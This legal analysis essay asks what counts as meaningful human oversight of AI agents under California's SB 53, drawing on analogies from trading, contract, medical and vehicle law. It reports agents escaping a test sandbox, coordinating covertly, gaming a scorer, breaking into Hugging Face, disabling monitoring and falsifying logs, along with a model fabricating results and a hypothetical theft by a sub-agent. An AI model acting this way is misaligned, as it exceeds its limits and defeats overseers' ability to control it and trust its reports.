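In the EU, trading can count as algorithmic even if a trader must authorize orders before they go to market. The non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, concludes that it does if an algorithm determined any of the order's parameters. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, warns clients that even seemingly basic automation could fall under the rules for this reason.

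This test is too strict for the oversight clause. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so every agent would fail the test, including one whose user read and understood every command. The EU definition also includes the word "limited", which the oversight clause does not. The EU definition is meant to make firms test and control their algorithms, which is no less necessary when a human gives the final approval.

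A court could still borrow the method of going through the stages and asking who decided each one. In the espionage campaign, people chose the target and decided when to break in, while Claude chose which weakness to exploit and how. This is more informative than the estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, because a person's 10% might include the decision that everything else depended on.

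ESMA also considered chains in which one firm's algorithm generates an order and a second firm executes it. The second firm is responsible for complying with the trading rules, and neither firm can transfer its regulatory accountability by contract. The law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, finds it unclear how this would work in practice. Accountability is a separate issue from whether anyone was watching, but under the oversight clause a contract can't replace supervision either. If a company rents agents from a supplier that promises to supervise them, somebody at one of the two companies still has to do it.

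**Electronic agents.** American contract law already defines software that acts alone. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)*, a model law for the states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to one, in whole or in part, "without review or action by an individual". According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted the model law. New York, the exception, has its own statute on electronic signatures. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, adds that the review or action must be absent "at the time of the action or response".

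These definitions help the state in one respect. The model law's official comment explains that an electronic agent can deal with others without further attention from the party that activated it, so the drafters did not regard activating a program as reviewing what it did next. Likewise, under the federal wording, a person who approved a plan earlier in the day has not thereby reviewed the actions that followed.

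The comment also treats each participant separately. In its example, a carmaker's computer automatically orders parts from a supplier. If an employee of the supplier reviews and accepts the order, only the carmaker's side of the transaction is automated. Likewise, supervising one agent in a chain does not by itself amount to supervising the agent at the other end.

Developers can point out that the definition does not require the review to be "meaningful", so a glance might be enough. The model law also has a different aim, which is to make electronic contracts binding when no human was involved. Ohio's version, reproduced on the legal database Trellis, lets electronic agents form a contract even if nobody was aware of what they did, so a company can be bound by a deal its software made that no one there oversaw. Oversight should be judged separately from liability for AI agents too, because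 a finding that nobody oversaw a theft does not decide who has to pay for it.

### AI supervisors and people who read summaries

Companies often use one AI model to monitor others, as Anthropic does in Claude Code's auto mode. The clause refers to human oversight, so monitoring by an AI model alone does not count.

If configuring a monitor counted as human oversight, a developer could take every agent out of the branch by shipping it with one. A developer might still argue that the monitor's work is indirect human oversight because a person chose and configured it, and there is a little support for this in Europe. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* describes automated oversight as an indirect form of human involvement. But those guidelines concern how independently a system must operate to count as AI. The EU AI Act's rule on overseeing high-risk systems,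 reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, refers to "natural persons".

An AI monitor can still help a person oversee an agent. A hotel's night manager relies on smoke alarms instead of walking every corridor, and most people would say the manager is looking after the building. But if an alarm fails, the manager may not know there is a fire. Similarly, a monitor that alerts an engineer to a suspicious login lets the engineer oversee that login, but if the monitor misses or approves it, no human has considered it.

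The more common problem is that a person reads only the coordinating agent's reports, which can be wrong. In the espionage campaign, Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally fabricated data, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because the operators had to check Claude's claims.

Summaries can also mislead even when every statement in them is true. Suppose a sub-agent reports that it "gained access with a password found in an old file". The coordinator combines this with thirty-nine other reports and tells the user that "all forty systems are accessible". The user has no reason to suspect that the sub-agent used somebody else's password. Another layer of agents would remove still more detail.

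Reading a summary can count as oversight. Senior managers supervise people mostly through reports, and a reader can learn what matters from a two-line summary that accurately describes the harmful act. If it reads "this will wipe the data of 3,000 other customers" and the user approves, a human has overseen the deletion, even without seeing any code. If the summary leaves out the deletion, the user has not reviewed that conduct. If the summary is false, much depends, as with the 900 supplier payments, on whether the reader checked it against the records.

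### How well agents check one another

An AI supervisor may prevent harm even though it is not human, so a developer forecasting catastrophic risk needs to know how reliable such supervision is. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared how single agents and teams of agents running on the same model handled the same tasks. For the software tasks, each team had one manager and eight programmers.

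In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and the cost limit.

The teams chose safety less often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to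 17. A developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the problem once they found it. Across all five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. Once the researchers accounted for those three behaviors, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where the behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

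The researchers had agents review one another's work, assigned separate reviewers, and had the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with power to change any part of it, and having the manager write a safety specification for the team.

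The study covered only Anthropic's models, used an AI model to classify the agents' behavior, and included no tasks in which an agent committed a crime. It is still good evidence that a developer should not treat each layer of AI review as another independent chance to catch a problem. It also suggests that human supervision through summaries is limited, because if no agent tests the finished work, the manager has no problem to report and the person who reads its summary will not learn of one.

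When a developer forecasts the risk of a harm, it can reasonably give some credit to a well-tested AI agent acting as safety lead, because that agent may make the harm less likely. After an incident, however, the agent's approval is not evidence of human oversight.

### One person, forty sub-agents and one approval

Suppose a firm that recovers lost cryptocurrency asks a coordinating agent to retrieve funds for 40 clients. The coordinator creates a sub-agent for each client, and each sub-agent takes 50 actions, for a total of 2,000. The 23rd sub-agent can't find its client's money. It discovers a flaw in an exchange's withdrawal system and takes $1.2 billion that belongs to strangers. It does this in three actions: it logs in as an administrator, raises the withdrawal limit and sends the funds. One employee supervises the project and gives one approval.

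| What the employee approved | Did a human meaningfully oversee the theft? |
|---|---|
| The goal, "recover our clients' lost funds" | No. This is only the first instruction |
| The plan to use 40 sub-agents, one for each client | No. The plan did not mention the exchange or its flaw |
| A summary, "ownership confirmed for all 40 clients, ready to transfer" | Probably not. It was false, and the employee checked nothing behind it |
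| The 23rd sub-agent's transfer, with the exchange, the amount and the method on the screen | Yes, if the employee read and understood it and a refusal would have stopped it |

In every row the employee approved one thing and the agents took 2,000 actions, so the answer depends on what the employee saw rather than on the ratio of approvals to actions. If the coordinator had examined the 23rd sub-agent's transfer and approved it, the answers would be the same, because the coordinator is not human. They would also be the same if the exchange's security staff had noticed the theft and saved the last $100 million, because the staff had no power over the agents.

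The two older definitions give different results for the last row. Under the EU trading test, the transfer still involved "limited or no human intervention", since the sub-agent chose the method and the amount. Under the federal definition of an electronic agent, the sub-agent was not acting alone, because the employee reviewed the transfer when it happened. The oversight clause should follow the federal definition here, but also require that the review be meaningful.

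The numbers matter more in a forecast, when nobody knows which sub-agent will go wrong. Reading all 2,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take nearly 17 hours. If the employee read 100 actions chosen at random, they would have about a 14% chance of seeing at least one of the three harmful ones. With 400 sub-agents and the same 100 checks, the chance would fall to about 1.5%. A developer that expects its customers to supervise large teams by spot checks should therefore assume those customers will usually miss a short theft inside a long job.

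## When oversight must happen: live monitoring, standby control and later review

A spot check can find a theft too late to stop it. If the money was transferred at midnight, an employee who reads 100 of an agent's actions the next morning may see exactly what went wrong but be unable to do anything about it. Whether that review counts as oversight depends on when a human had to be involved, which the oversight clause doesn't specify.

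The wording suggests that oversight must happen during the conduct. The model must be engaging in conduct "with" no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and "with" normally describes what accompanies an event while it happens. If a man crosses a lake with no life jacket, putting one on at the far shore doesn't change how he crossed. "Intervention" also fits only during the conduct, since nobody can intervene in something that has ended.

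"Supervision" is a looser term that can include later review. A shop manager supervises the night shift partly by checking the till in the morning, and a senior accountant supervises a junior one by reading finished accounts. A developer can fairly say that someone who reads an agent's log every day is supervising it in the same way. But the manager checks the till largely because the same people will be working again that night. If a cashier empties the safe and leaves the country, the manager will discover the theft in the morning, but few people would say that the manager had supervised it.

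### Medicare's three degrees of supervision

American health law grades supervision by how close the supervisor is. Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays for most diagnostic tests only if a physician or another qualified practitioner supervises them. The regulation, which appears in the eCFR's *Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests*, sets three levels:

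- **General supervision:** the test takes place under the physician's overall direction and control, but the physician doesn't have to be there. The physician stays responsible for training the staff and maintaining the equipment.
- **Direct supervision:** the physician is in the office suite and "immediately available" to help throughout the test, though not necessarily in the room.
- **Personal supervision:** the physician is in the room during the procedure.

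As of 2026, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, permanently allows direct supervision of most services over live video, but not over audio-only calls. Seeing what is happening therefore seems to matter more than being in the building. By that reasoning, an engineer who watches an agent from another city can supervise it as well as one who sits beside the server.

General supervision is a developer's best legal support for a light standard, because the physician can supervise from miles away. But the comparison is imperfect, because in a clinic a trained person carries out the test and can notice trouble and call for help, while an AI agent may be working with no person present. General supervision also involves more than reading the results afterward. According to the law firm Katten, the Medicare agency has explained that staff under general supervision "are being monitored and receiving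 guidance" from a physician.

Medicare requires less supervision for better-trained staff. Where state law allows, certain radiology assistants need only direct supervision for a test that would otherwise require a physician in the room. A developer might argue that a more reliable agent likewise needs less watching. That may be sound safety policy, but, like the Pentagon's word "appropriate", it concerns how much supervision an agent needed, not how much it had.

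### Having the power to stop an agent and using it

The US Supreme Court has been stricter about supervision that is merely possible. North Carolina's dental licensing board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, sent at least 47 letters telling people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Federal Trade Commission accused the board of suppressing competition, and the board claimed the states' immunity from antitrust law.

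In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the board could be immune from federal antitrust law only if the state actively supervised it, and that the state had not done so. State officials must "have and exercise power to review" particular acts, according to the decision on FindLaw, and the "mere potential" for supervision is not enough. A supervisor must review the substance of a decision and be able to veto or change it.

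This is an antitrust case, and courts dislike antitrust immunity, which gave the Court a reason to be demanding that doesn't apply to the oversight clause. The Court also required "active" supervision, which may be a higher standard than "meaningful". But its underlying concern still applies, because a frontier developer benefits if a human was overseeing its model, and a private party shouldn't get the benefit of being supervised when nobody supervised it.

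The Court required officials to review the act and decide whether to approve or veto it, but they didn't have to veto anything. Likewise, a person overseeing an AI agent has to pay enough attention to decide whether to use the stop button, but doesn't have to use it.

**Live monitoring.** An operator who watches and understands a live display, and could stop the agent, has overseen what it does. Having the power to intervene while looking at something else shouldn't be enough to count as oversight.

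**Standby control** is harder to judge because it covers engineers who wait for an alert as well as those who watch. Suppose an on-call engineer can shut an agent down from her phone, but no alert comes and she sleeps while the agent commits a theft. The better view is that she did not oversee the agent during the theft, because nothing prompted her to consider stopping it. The developer could cite Medicare's direct supervision standard, under which a physician down the hall is supervising a test even if nobody calls. But that physician relies on a person in the room to call, while the engineer relied on software that failed.

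An alert that reaches her in time lets her oversee what it describes, but only if she reads it.

**After-the-fact review.** A reviewer has no power over a completed act but may still have power over what the agent does next. How useful that power is depends on how fast the harm develops.

### A timing test

Oversight can prevent a harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to irreversible harm

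Timing starts at the first sign the person could have seen. The last term is the time until the harm becomes *irreversible*, because a person can still prevent a loss after a bad payment is sent, if the bank can recall it.

The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. In the fast case, the freight company's agent logs in to the storage provider's systems, and four minutes later it begins wiping data that nobody can restore. In the slow case, an agent makes one fraudulent payment of $40 million every day for 30 days, totaling $1.2 billion, and someone reviews the payments at the end of each week.

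| | Fast intrusion, engineer on call | Fast intrusion, engineer watching | Slow fraud, weekly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 7 days |
| Time to decide | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 1 day |
| Time to stop | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 day |
| Total | 8 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 9 days |
| Time to irreversible harm | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 26 days to pass $1 billion |
| Soon enough? | No | Yes | Yes, for most of the loss |

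The on-call engineer would fail even if she decided instantly, because the alert takes five minutes to reach her. A company could fix this by making the agent pause whenever it raises an alert. The agent would then need her approval to continue, and the data would stay safe however long she took to decide. Delaying the harm can work as well as speeding up the human, and a bank that holds large payments for two days uses the same approach.

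In the fraud, the first weekly review comes too late to stop seven payments. If the reviewer finds the pattern and the company stops the agent by the end of the ninth day, the loss is $360 million and the other $840 million is never paid. The same review is therefore after-the-fact for the first week but timely for the last three. A monthly review would come after the final payment, too late to prevent any of the loss.

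Suppose the fraud runs for the full month anyway. If the reviewer read the first week's payments, understood them and let the agent continue, a human oversaw the later payments, at least while they were of the same kind. If the reviewer skipped the weekly check, no human oversaw the payments, even though the company had a review procedure. If the agent changed its method in the second week, the reviewer would have learned little about the new payments from reading the first week's.

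The state could object that nobody was overseeing the first seven payments when they went out, and that those payments contributed materially to a single incident. The objection has some force on a literal reading. But if a company reviews a slow, repetitive activity often enough to prevent most of the harm, it is hard to say the activity had *no* meaningful supervision just because nobody watched every payment.

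Passing the test shows only that someone could have overseen the agent effectively, not that anyone did. Failing it is more informative, because if no person could have detected and stopped the act in time, only an earlier approval of that act can count on the quality reading. A developer forecasting risk should expect oversight to fail the test more often as agents get faster, because an engineer will still need a minute to read the alert.

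### The Tempe crash

The best measured example of someone who had the power to intervene and didn't use it is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

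| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detected the pedestrian but did not identify her correctly |
| 3.9 seconds | The car left a curve, and an attentive driver would have had the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent |
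| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | She began to steer left |

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. This operator had the same brakes, steering wheel and authority to use them, but she had one second instead, solely because she was not paying attention.

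A standby arrangement would have failed too. The system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so an operator who waited for a warning would have had almost no time to react. Yet Uber had designed the car to hold back hard braking for a second in such emergencies, partly to let the operator take control.

If the oversight clause applied to cars, the driver's steering 0.02 seconds before impact would be the clearest argument that "meaningful" modifies "intervention" as well as "oversight". She literally intervened, but it made no difference to the outcome. Her presence for the previous 19 minutes doesn't do much to show meaningful oversight either, because she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down and the question is whether she was overseeing the car when it hit someone.

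Uber also had a form of after-the-fact review. A camera in each test car recorded the operator, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely looked at the recordings. Regular checks could have revealed phone use on earlier trips and stopped it before the crash. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system to monitor operators live. The system alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

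### Why California's vehicle definitions are a poor model

California's Vehicle Code already defines "autonomous technology" as technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator", as reprinted in *AB1777*, a bill from the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session. The definition depends on what the car can do. A car is in autonomous mode "with or without a human actively supervising", according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' glossary. The code's text on LegiScan excludes driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

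These definitions would give the wrong answers if applied to AI agents. In California, a capable test car is autonomous even if its driver watches the road constantly, while a car with only driver assistance is not autonomous even if its driver is asleep. The oversight clause should give the opposite results, because it describes how the model was actually overseen, not what it could have done alone.

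Two details of the vehicle rules are still useful. "Monitoring" appears in the statute as an alternative to physical control, so California's legislature has treated a person who actively watches a machine as involved in running it. And the rules that the California DMV (2020) adopted for test cars referred to a driver or remote operator who must "continuously supervise" the car. Lawmakers who want constant attention can ask for it in one word, and SB 53 doesn't contain that word. (The definition of a test car may be changing. A draft that the California DMV (2026) proposed in January would make the presence of a person monitoring the car irrelevant to it.)

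### Tesla's inattentive drivers

Courts have looked more closely at attention in cases about Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

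Tesla blamed McGee, who was under the dashboard and not supervising the car. But the car had a system that detected inattention and gave audible warnings. If a driver ignored them, it recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had collected 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In June 2025 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, ruled that a jury could find the design defective because it did too little to keep drivers attentive.

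That August the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, CBT News reported, and the damages came to $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the verdict suggests that jurors accepted the theories about driver attention and letting Autopilot run on unsuitable roads. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed, and business groups support the appeal in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*.

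The case can help a developer forecast whether a human will respond to an agent's alerts, though it doesn't define supervision because it was about who should pay for a defective product. A company whose own records show a customer repeatedly ignoring warnings can't easily assume that the customer will respond to the next one. If an agent's alerts go unanswered in 23 sessions, the developer should treat the 24th as unsupervised. After an incident, the log of those alerts would be strong evidence that the agent had no standby control in practice.

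The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a decision that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in Tesla's advertising were misleading, because the cars could not drive themselves. Tesla had by then renamed the second product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its license to sell cars after it stopped using the Autopilot brand in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). It is contesting the ruling in court (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*).

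Tesla's old product names understated how much supervising drivers had to do. An AI developer is more likely to err the other way, by calling an agent "supervised" because the instructions tell customers to watch it. That label is at most evidence of what customers were supposed to do.

### The case for logs and audits

The best argument for counting later review begins with "oversight", the loosest of the three nouns. Congress oversees federal agencies largely by holding hearings about what they have already done, and this is widely accepted as oversight. A football referee oversees a match without being able to prevent any particular foul. Logs may also be the only practical way to examine an agent that takes several actions a second. If only live attention counts, a company with excellent audits is treated no better than one that keeps no records, and may have less reason to pay for them.

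Some of this is right. Later review can affect what happens next. The referee can't undo a foul but can send a player off, and a congressional hearing can lead to a new law or a smaller budget. An audit of an AI agent can also do this if someone acts on it by changing the agent's instructions, narrowing its permissions or shutting it down before the next harmful act.

The argument doesn't justify counting a review of the harmful act itself after the harm is done. After a billion-dollar theft, the victim and the police always investigate eventually, and the developer's own staff must study the event to decide whether to report it. If those examinations counted, no discovered theft could be unsupervised, and a developer could defeat the element by preparing the report.

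A developer might propose a narrower rule that counts only reviews scheduled before the incident. That avoids the absurd result, but a review scheduled for Friday cannot stop a theft on Tuesday. Like the police, the reviewer acts only after the theft, though with better access to the files.

Logs and audits mainly serve accountability. They help establish who started the agent, what it did and who ignored the warnings, and a company needs them to repair the damage and to prove that somebody was watching. Control requires a person who can still change the result. Logs can also support control if the agent runs long enough for a reviewer to intervene. A daily review should therefore carry real weight as oversight of an agent that pays invoices over a month, but almost none for one that can empty an account in five minutes.

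## The standard applied to the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking one of the company's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. OpenAI's logs were detailed enough to reconstruct the attack almost minute by minute, but the company did so only after the attack had ended. The same month, a model being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, submitted malicious code to a real software project. Neither incident is known to have caused anything like the harm that SB 53 requires, so nobody has had to decide whether a human meaningfully oversaw the agents. The incidents are still useful for examining how the oversight clause might apply.

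### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could really do. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part.

The best independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a Redwood Research researcher and two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. As KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, summarized the instructions,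 OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company's servers.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's production system and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents also reached five customer datasets, in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

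### Who was watching

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used an improvised message board and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| June 26–27 | Took control of an internal OpenAI server | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test did not have to stop |
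| July 4–6 | Overloaded the same server until it failed | Staff investigated a second alert, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| July 7–8 | Reached the internet again on July 8 | OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
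| July 19–20 | Attacked OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI staff investigated a third alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

By its own account, OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it ended. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's report, its own alert of July 19 came first. The difference may affect how a judge views the company's monitoring, but it doesn't affect the oversight clause, because in both accounts nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening.

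Nearly all the evidence about OpenAI's staff comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators concentrated on the agents' behavior, and the company's own investigation was outside their scope. OpenAI's account of the warnings is still fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent alerts that it handled badly. In its first statement, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face described an attack driven "end to end" by an autonomous system. That is weaker evidence, because Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were involved and could not see whether a person was watching them.

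### Whether anyone meaningfully oversaw the attack

OpenAI's staff started the tests, but a first instruction is not oversight of what follows, and this instruction did not mention Hugging Face.

OpenAI's best argument is that on-call staff looked at what the agents were doing on June 27 and let them continue, since watching, understanding and choosing not to intervene can be meaningful oversight. But the staff were examining activity inside OpenAI's own network, during an earlier test two weeks before the break-in. As in the month-long payment fraud, an early review counts as oversight of later conduct only if that conduct is of the same kind, and an attack on another company differs in kind from trouble on an internal server.

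The response on July 5 and 6 was an intervention, but not in the attack that followed. It would have prevented the attack if it had worked. The agents found another way to the internet about two days later, and nobody at OpenAI intervened after that.

OpenAI might have a stronger argument under the quantity reading if a court treated everything from June to July as one course of conduct, since two investigations and a shutdown are more than trivial contact. The standard's wording makes it difficult to treat the period that way, because the conduct that needs oversight is the cyberattack.

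The staff who investigated on June 27 knew about the message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that it existed or appreciate why it mattered. The staff were like the clerk who sees the transfers, and the leaders were like the administrator who could stop them. Unless the staff told the leaders what they knew, neither group was overseeing the agents' cooperation.

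METR found that many of the agents, in two separate batches, stopped early on July 12, and the investigators could not determine why. This could complicate the answer. If an OpenAI employee ended those runs to free up computers, that person would have cut short an attack without knowing about it. People do sometimes intervene by accident, but on the quality reading this would not be *meaningful* intervention, because the employee had no information about the attack and might as easily have left the agents running. An investigator should still find out who or what ended the runs.

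The agents supervised one another, but this doesn't count as human supervision because no human was involved. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Other agents adopted signals such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP". Hugging Face's defenders were human, but on the better reading their involvement doesn't count either, because they had no power over the models.

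On the known facts, no human meaningfully oversaw the attack. In the 2025 espionage campaign, by contrast, human operators reviewed findings and approved the break-ins.

### Could people have kept up?

It is easy to overstate how much work following the agents would have taken, which matters because OpenAI might reply that nobody could have followed so many. Hugging Face's technical timeline counts about 17,600 attacker actions, not separate attacks, and Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed. They were spread over almost 108 hours, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13, an average of one every 22 seconds. Dividing by only the two and a half days that the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems would overstate the rate, at one every 12 seconds, because the count begins before they got in.

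If a person spent 30 seconds on each action:

17,600 × 30 seconds ≈ 147 hours of review

147 hours ÷ 108 hours ≈ 1.4 reviewers at all times

Six reviewers working eight-hour shifts, two at a time, could have covered the average load, but they would have needed help at busy times. If half of the actions had fallen within 12 hours, seven reviewers would have had to work at once.

A company that launches tens of thousands of agents can afford six reviewers, but they might not have achieved much. They would have needed to know which agents to watch. Each reviewer could have faced as many as 960 actions in a shift, and Anthropic's testers were already missing almost every dangerous command after 50 requests. The agents' messages would have revealed more, but the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Reading those at the same speed would have taken about five people working around the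 clock.

Nobody needed to read everything, though. A person who understood on July 8 that the agents had reached the internet would have had about three days to stop them before the first confirmed breach of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since introduced software that monitors the models' written reasoning, and it estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Its new procedure aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being discovered. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. This arrangement would pass the timing test, because an hour plus the time needed to stop the agents is far less than a day.

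The company that built the monitor made that estimate after learning what to look for. According to Boone, the state's complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An engineer who relies on an alert has no standby control over an agent that can turn the alert off.

### Why the state did not require a report

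California's Office of Emergency Services said in August that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. "Threshold" most naturally refers to the scale of the harm, and the facts support that reading. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Senator Wiener thought Governor Newsom should have accepted his original, broader bill.

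| Element | The Hugging Face intrusion | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Models that a frontier developer was using internally | Almost certainly |
| Conduct | Unauthorized entry into another company's systems, a cyberattack on any likely definition | Yes |
| Human involvement | No known human oversight of the attack while it was happening | Yes, on the better view |
| Causation | The models chose the target and carried out the attack | Yes |
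| Foreseeable and material risk | The state and OpenAI disagree | Open to argument |
| Size of harm | No reported deaths or serious injuries, and no sign of losses above $1 billion | No |

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, though its chief executive later saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. But a cyberattack is enough under the definition, whatever the developer intended.

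Foreseeability is harder to judge. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". After the alerts in June and early July, OpenAI could hardly say that an escape was unimaginable. But the statutory definition of risk concerns a disaster, and a company might foresee a break-in without foreseeing a billion-dollar loss.

The incidents fall outside the autonomous-conduct branch because the harm was too small. The agents mostly copied data, and since the owners still have the originals, it would be hard to prove a large "loss" of property. The loss-of-control branch has the same harm threshold, so the incidents fall outside it too, although an escape from an isolated test otherwise fits that branch well. The separate duty to report a loss of control doesn't apply either, because it requires death or bodily injury.

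The remaining duty is to report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no actual harm results. METR found that agents researched ways to falsify their own records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, they succeeded in making one command look like another, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors finally saw, and that it found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

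OpenAI probably could not rely on the exception for tests designed to provoke deception, because ExploitGym measures hacking. The company would argue that the agents were trying to deceive a scorer, not its security staff, and that they failed. The state could answer that the scorer was one of the developer's controls and that the law covers the use of deception whether or not it works. The state would also have to show that the behavior revealed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which requires a forecast. One way would be to show that the models had become more likely to carry out a huge cyberattack with nobody supervising, so the oversight clause could matter here even without a billion-dollar loss. The state's case is therefore weaker on this ground than on the others, which gives some support to the Institute for Law & AI's doubts about it.

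### California v. OpenAI

Attorney General Bonta could sue under laws other than SB 53. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30 and filed the November suit in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section that allows a public body to abate a public nuisance, but not SB 53.

The caption doesn't rule out claims based on SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so a plaintiff can use it to sue over violations of other statutes. The state could try to rely on SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which applies even if no disaster has happened. But it can also argue, without invoking SB 53, that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, and so avoid a dispute over that law's good-faith defense.

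The allegations about monitoring are central to the suit. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight", but "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27.

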